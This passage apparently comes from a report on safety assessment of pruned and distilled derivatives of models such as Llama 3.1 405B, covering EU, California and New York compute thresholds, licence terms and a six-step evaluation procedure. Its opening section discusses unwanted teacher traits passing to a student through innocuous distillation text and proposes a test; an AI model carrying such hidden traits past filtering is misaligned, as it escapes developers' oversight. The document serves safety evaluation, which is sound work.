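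A pruned student meets these conditions only partly. It can be treated as a copy of the parent with the removed weights fixed at zero, so it shares the remaining weights but not the full starting point. Its outputs now differ from the teacher's because of both the pruning damage and the teacher's change. The damage is much larger at first, and the student also responds differently to changes in its weights, so the product above could be negative. The proof therefore doesn't cover pruned students, but the effect might still occur, particularly after light pruning or once distillation has repaired most of the damage.

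The transfer of traits through ordinary text matters most when the teacher has had training that the student's starting weights haven't. When a developer prunes a model and uses the same model as teacher, the remaining weights may already hold any trait the parent had, so the student doesn't need to pick it up from the text. But Mistral also tried post-trained versions of Mistral Small 3.1 as teachers during pretraining. If a developer prunes a base model and uses its post-trained version as the teacher, tendencies from post-training could pass to the student through ordinary text. These tendencies could be useful, such as refusing dangerous requests, or they could be unwanted ones that the developer never noticed.

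There appears to be no published test with pruned students. A small one would be enough to start with:

1. Fine-tune a copy of a base model to have a harmless trait, such as a favourite animal.
2. Prune the original base model, which lacks the trait.
3. Distil the altered copy into the pruned model, using text that never mentions animals.
4. Do the same with a student of the same shape that starts from random weights, and with one pruned from an unrelated model.

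If only the first student acquires the trait, shared weights are the likely cause. Repeating the test at several pruning ratios would show how much a developer must prune before the effect disappears. Until then, an evaluator shouldn't assume that filtering the retraining text keeps a teacher's unwanted traits out of the student.

### What the rules require

Under legal rules, whether anyone has to reassess a derivative depends mainly on training compute. For example, an outside company might derive a 4-billion-parameter model from Llama 3.1 405B with 94 billion retraining tokens. By the usual approximation, Meta used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train the parent. The company would use about 7.8 × 10²² in total, with 2.3 × 10²¹ for training the student and 7.6 × 10²² for running the parent as its teacher.

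#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires its provider to assess and reduce that risk. The 405B parent exceeds this threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical indicator of such a change is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

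The threshold is a third of the parent's training compute, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about 150 times what the company would use. Even with the teacher's compute included, the company would have to retrain on about 15 trillion tokens to reach it. By this indicator, the company would not become a provider.

The compute indicator suits fine-tuning much better than pruning. The Commission reasons that modifications usually involve training on more data, so compute roughly reflects how much the model has changed. But removing 99 percent of a model's weights takes almost no compute and changes its capabilities enormously. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the one-third rule as the condition for becoming a provider, whereas Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes it as a presumption within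 a case-by-case assessment. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

A company that did become a provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, even for a 4B model, because the guidelines presume that a modified version of a systemic-risk model also poses systemic risk. The company could then argue that its model is far less capable than the most advanced ones, and should have little trouble showing it.

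Under the guidelines, when a developer builds a model from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts towards the new model's total. The compute used to train a teacher for distillation need not count. In the usual pruning recipe, the parent provides the student's initial weights and also acts as its teacher. A 4B student that started from random weights would have a total of 7.8 × 10²² operations, below even the 10²³ that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. A pruned student of the same size would inherit the parent's 3.6 × 10²⁵ and exceed the systemic-risk threshold. It would inherit only 3.6 × 10²³ if compute were counted in proportion to the 1 percent of weights that survive pruning, but the guidelines don't provide for this.

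The rules also depend on who does the pruning. The Commission treats anything a provider develops from its own large pretraining run as the same model, and names distillation as an example. If Meta derived the 4B model itself, it would legally be part of the 405B model, and Meta would have to keep assessing its risks. Because Llama 3.1 came out before August 2025, Meta has until August 2, 2027 to comply. For newer models, the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

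Anyone relying on these thresholds should check whether the scope guidelines have been revised. Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to July 18, 2026, exactly a year after the date on the Commission's page. The later date is probably a mistake, but the Commission has said it will update the guidelines when necessary.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which uses almost the same definition, will apply from January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Llama 3.1 405B was trained with slightly more than a third of that many operations, so neither law covers the parent or the derivative.

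The original RAISE Act had a separate rule for distilled models. It covered models trained from a frontier model through "knowledge distillation" if the compute for that step cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the legislature removed this rule in the amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. The rule would have missed many derivatives anyway. The example derivation would cost only around $130,000, assuming half of an H100's peak speed and $3 per GPU-hour.

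The laws could matter for derivatives of larger parents. A 405-billion-parameter model would pass 10²⁶ operations if trained on more than about 41 trillion tokens. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text, counts compute from both the original training run and later modifications, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, that much compute. An outsider who prunes the released model therefore seems to fall outside the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) likewise places companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models outside the law, though it doesn't address pruning.

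The parent's own developer would have to publish a transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and explain in their published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial. These developers therefore have considerable freedom to decide whether their pruned models need a new report.

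The New York text also defines deploying a model as making it available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A developer that releases open weights arguably should consider foreseeable pruning when it first assesses the parent, because outsiders who prune the model later may have no such duty.

#### The Llama and Mistral licences

The Llama 3.1 licence allows derivatives, including commercial ones. The maker must pass on the licence, display "Built with Llama", begin the model's name with "Llama" and follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which forbids work on weapons. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of the parent's release need separate permission. None of these terms requires a safety test. The Llama licences, including the one for Llama 3.2, also make users solely responsible for deciding whether using or redistributing the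 models is appropriate. A company that relies on Meta's weapons tests therefore does so at its own risk.

Under the EU guidelines, a licence with a limit based on the number of users doesn't count as free and open-source. If the derivative's maker became a provider, it therefore couldn't claim the exemptions for open-source models.

Mistral released Mistral NeMo, Mistral Small 3.1 and Ministral 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which requires makers of derivatives to keep the legal notices and mark the files they changed, but doesn't restrict harmful uses. Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model from 2024, came with a research licence instead, so anyone selling a derivative needs Mistral's permission.

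| Rule | 4B derivative made by an outsider | The same model made by Meta |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Probably no provider duties under the one-third indicator | Part of the 405B model, with continuing risk assessment |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1 licence | Naming, notices and use policy, but no tests | Doesn't bind Meta |

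An outside company could therefore release the example model without any of these rules clearly requiring a hazard test. Whether the parent's assessment is good enough is largely a technical judgement for that company, or for whoever decides to use its model.

### A decision procedure

An evaluator can make that judgement in six steps:

1. Find out what the parent's developer tested. The important details are the version of the model, whether its refusals were active, which tools it had and how far it stayed below the level considered dangerous. An old assessment may also have used much weaker tools than attackers have now.
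2. List everything that went into the derivative besides the parent's weights, including other teachers, the text for teacher correction and retraining, and any post-training. Test afresh any hazardous subject in which these could have added knowledge or skill.
3. Give the derivative and the parent the same short fine-tuning on harmless examples, so that a low score doesn't merely reflect poor recovery from pruning, as the depth-pruned Llama's early mathematics score did.
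4. Compare the two models on the same hazard questions, with refusals counted separately and both open and multiple-choice formats.
5. Test the derivative's refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and handling of private information directly. Repeat these tests on every quantized version that the developer releases.
6. Consider who could run the derivative but not the parent, and whether cheap repeated attempts would help them.

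For step 4, let D be the derivative's score minus the parent's, and SE the standard error of that difference. The evaluator chooses a small margin m in advance and accepts the parent's result if:

D + 1.645 × SE < m

This gives about 95 percent confidence that the derivative isn't better than its parent by more than m. If m is 2 points and SE is 1.25, a plausible value for closely related models on the WMDP biology questions, a derivative that scores 1 point below its parent passes, because −1 + 2.1 is 1.1, which is less than 2. One that scores 1 point above its parent gets 3.1, which is more than 2, so it needs its own assessment. The evaluator should apply the rule to each hazard separately, since an average could hide a gain in one of them.

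| Test of the parent | Can the derivative inherit the result? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical uplift studies | Yes, if it passes step 4 and the parent was well below the danger level | Specialist training data, a stronger teacher, or a parent with filtered or unlearned knowledge |
| Cyberattack tests | Only if it also does no better with many attempts on the same compute budget | New training in programming or tool use |
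| Refusals and jailbreaks | No | A parent that was already safe with its refusals removed makes failures less serious |
| Privacy and bias | No | Close agreement on a direct comparison would justify a shorter test |
| Records of training data | Yes, for the parent's share | The developer must add its own text and teachers |

If the parent's developer filtered out or unlearned hazardous knowledge, the evaluator should also check how quickly the derivative relearns it.

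A developer can apply the parent's result to the derivative in this way only if that result was favourable. If the parent gave dangerous help, a much smaller derivative may or may not do the same, so its developer should run the full tests before releasing it.

A day or two of question-based testing would probably be enough to confirm that the biological result for Llama 3.1 405B carries over to its 4B derivative, which was retrained on general text. The company would still need to run the refusal, jailbreak and privacy tests. If it then trained the model to write and run code, it should also repeat the cyber tests, even if the model's general scores hadn't changed.
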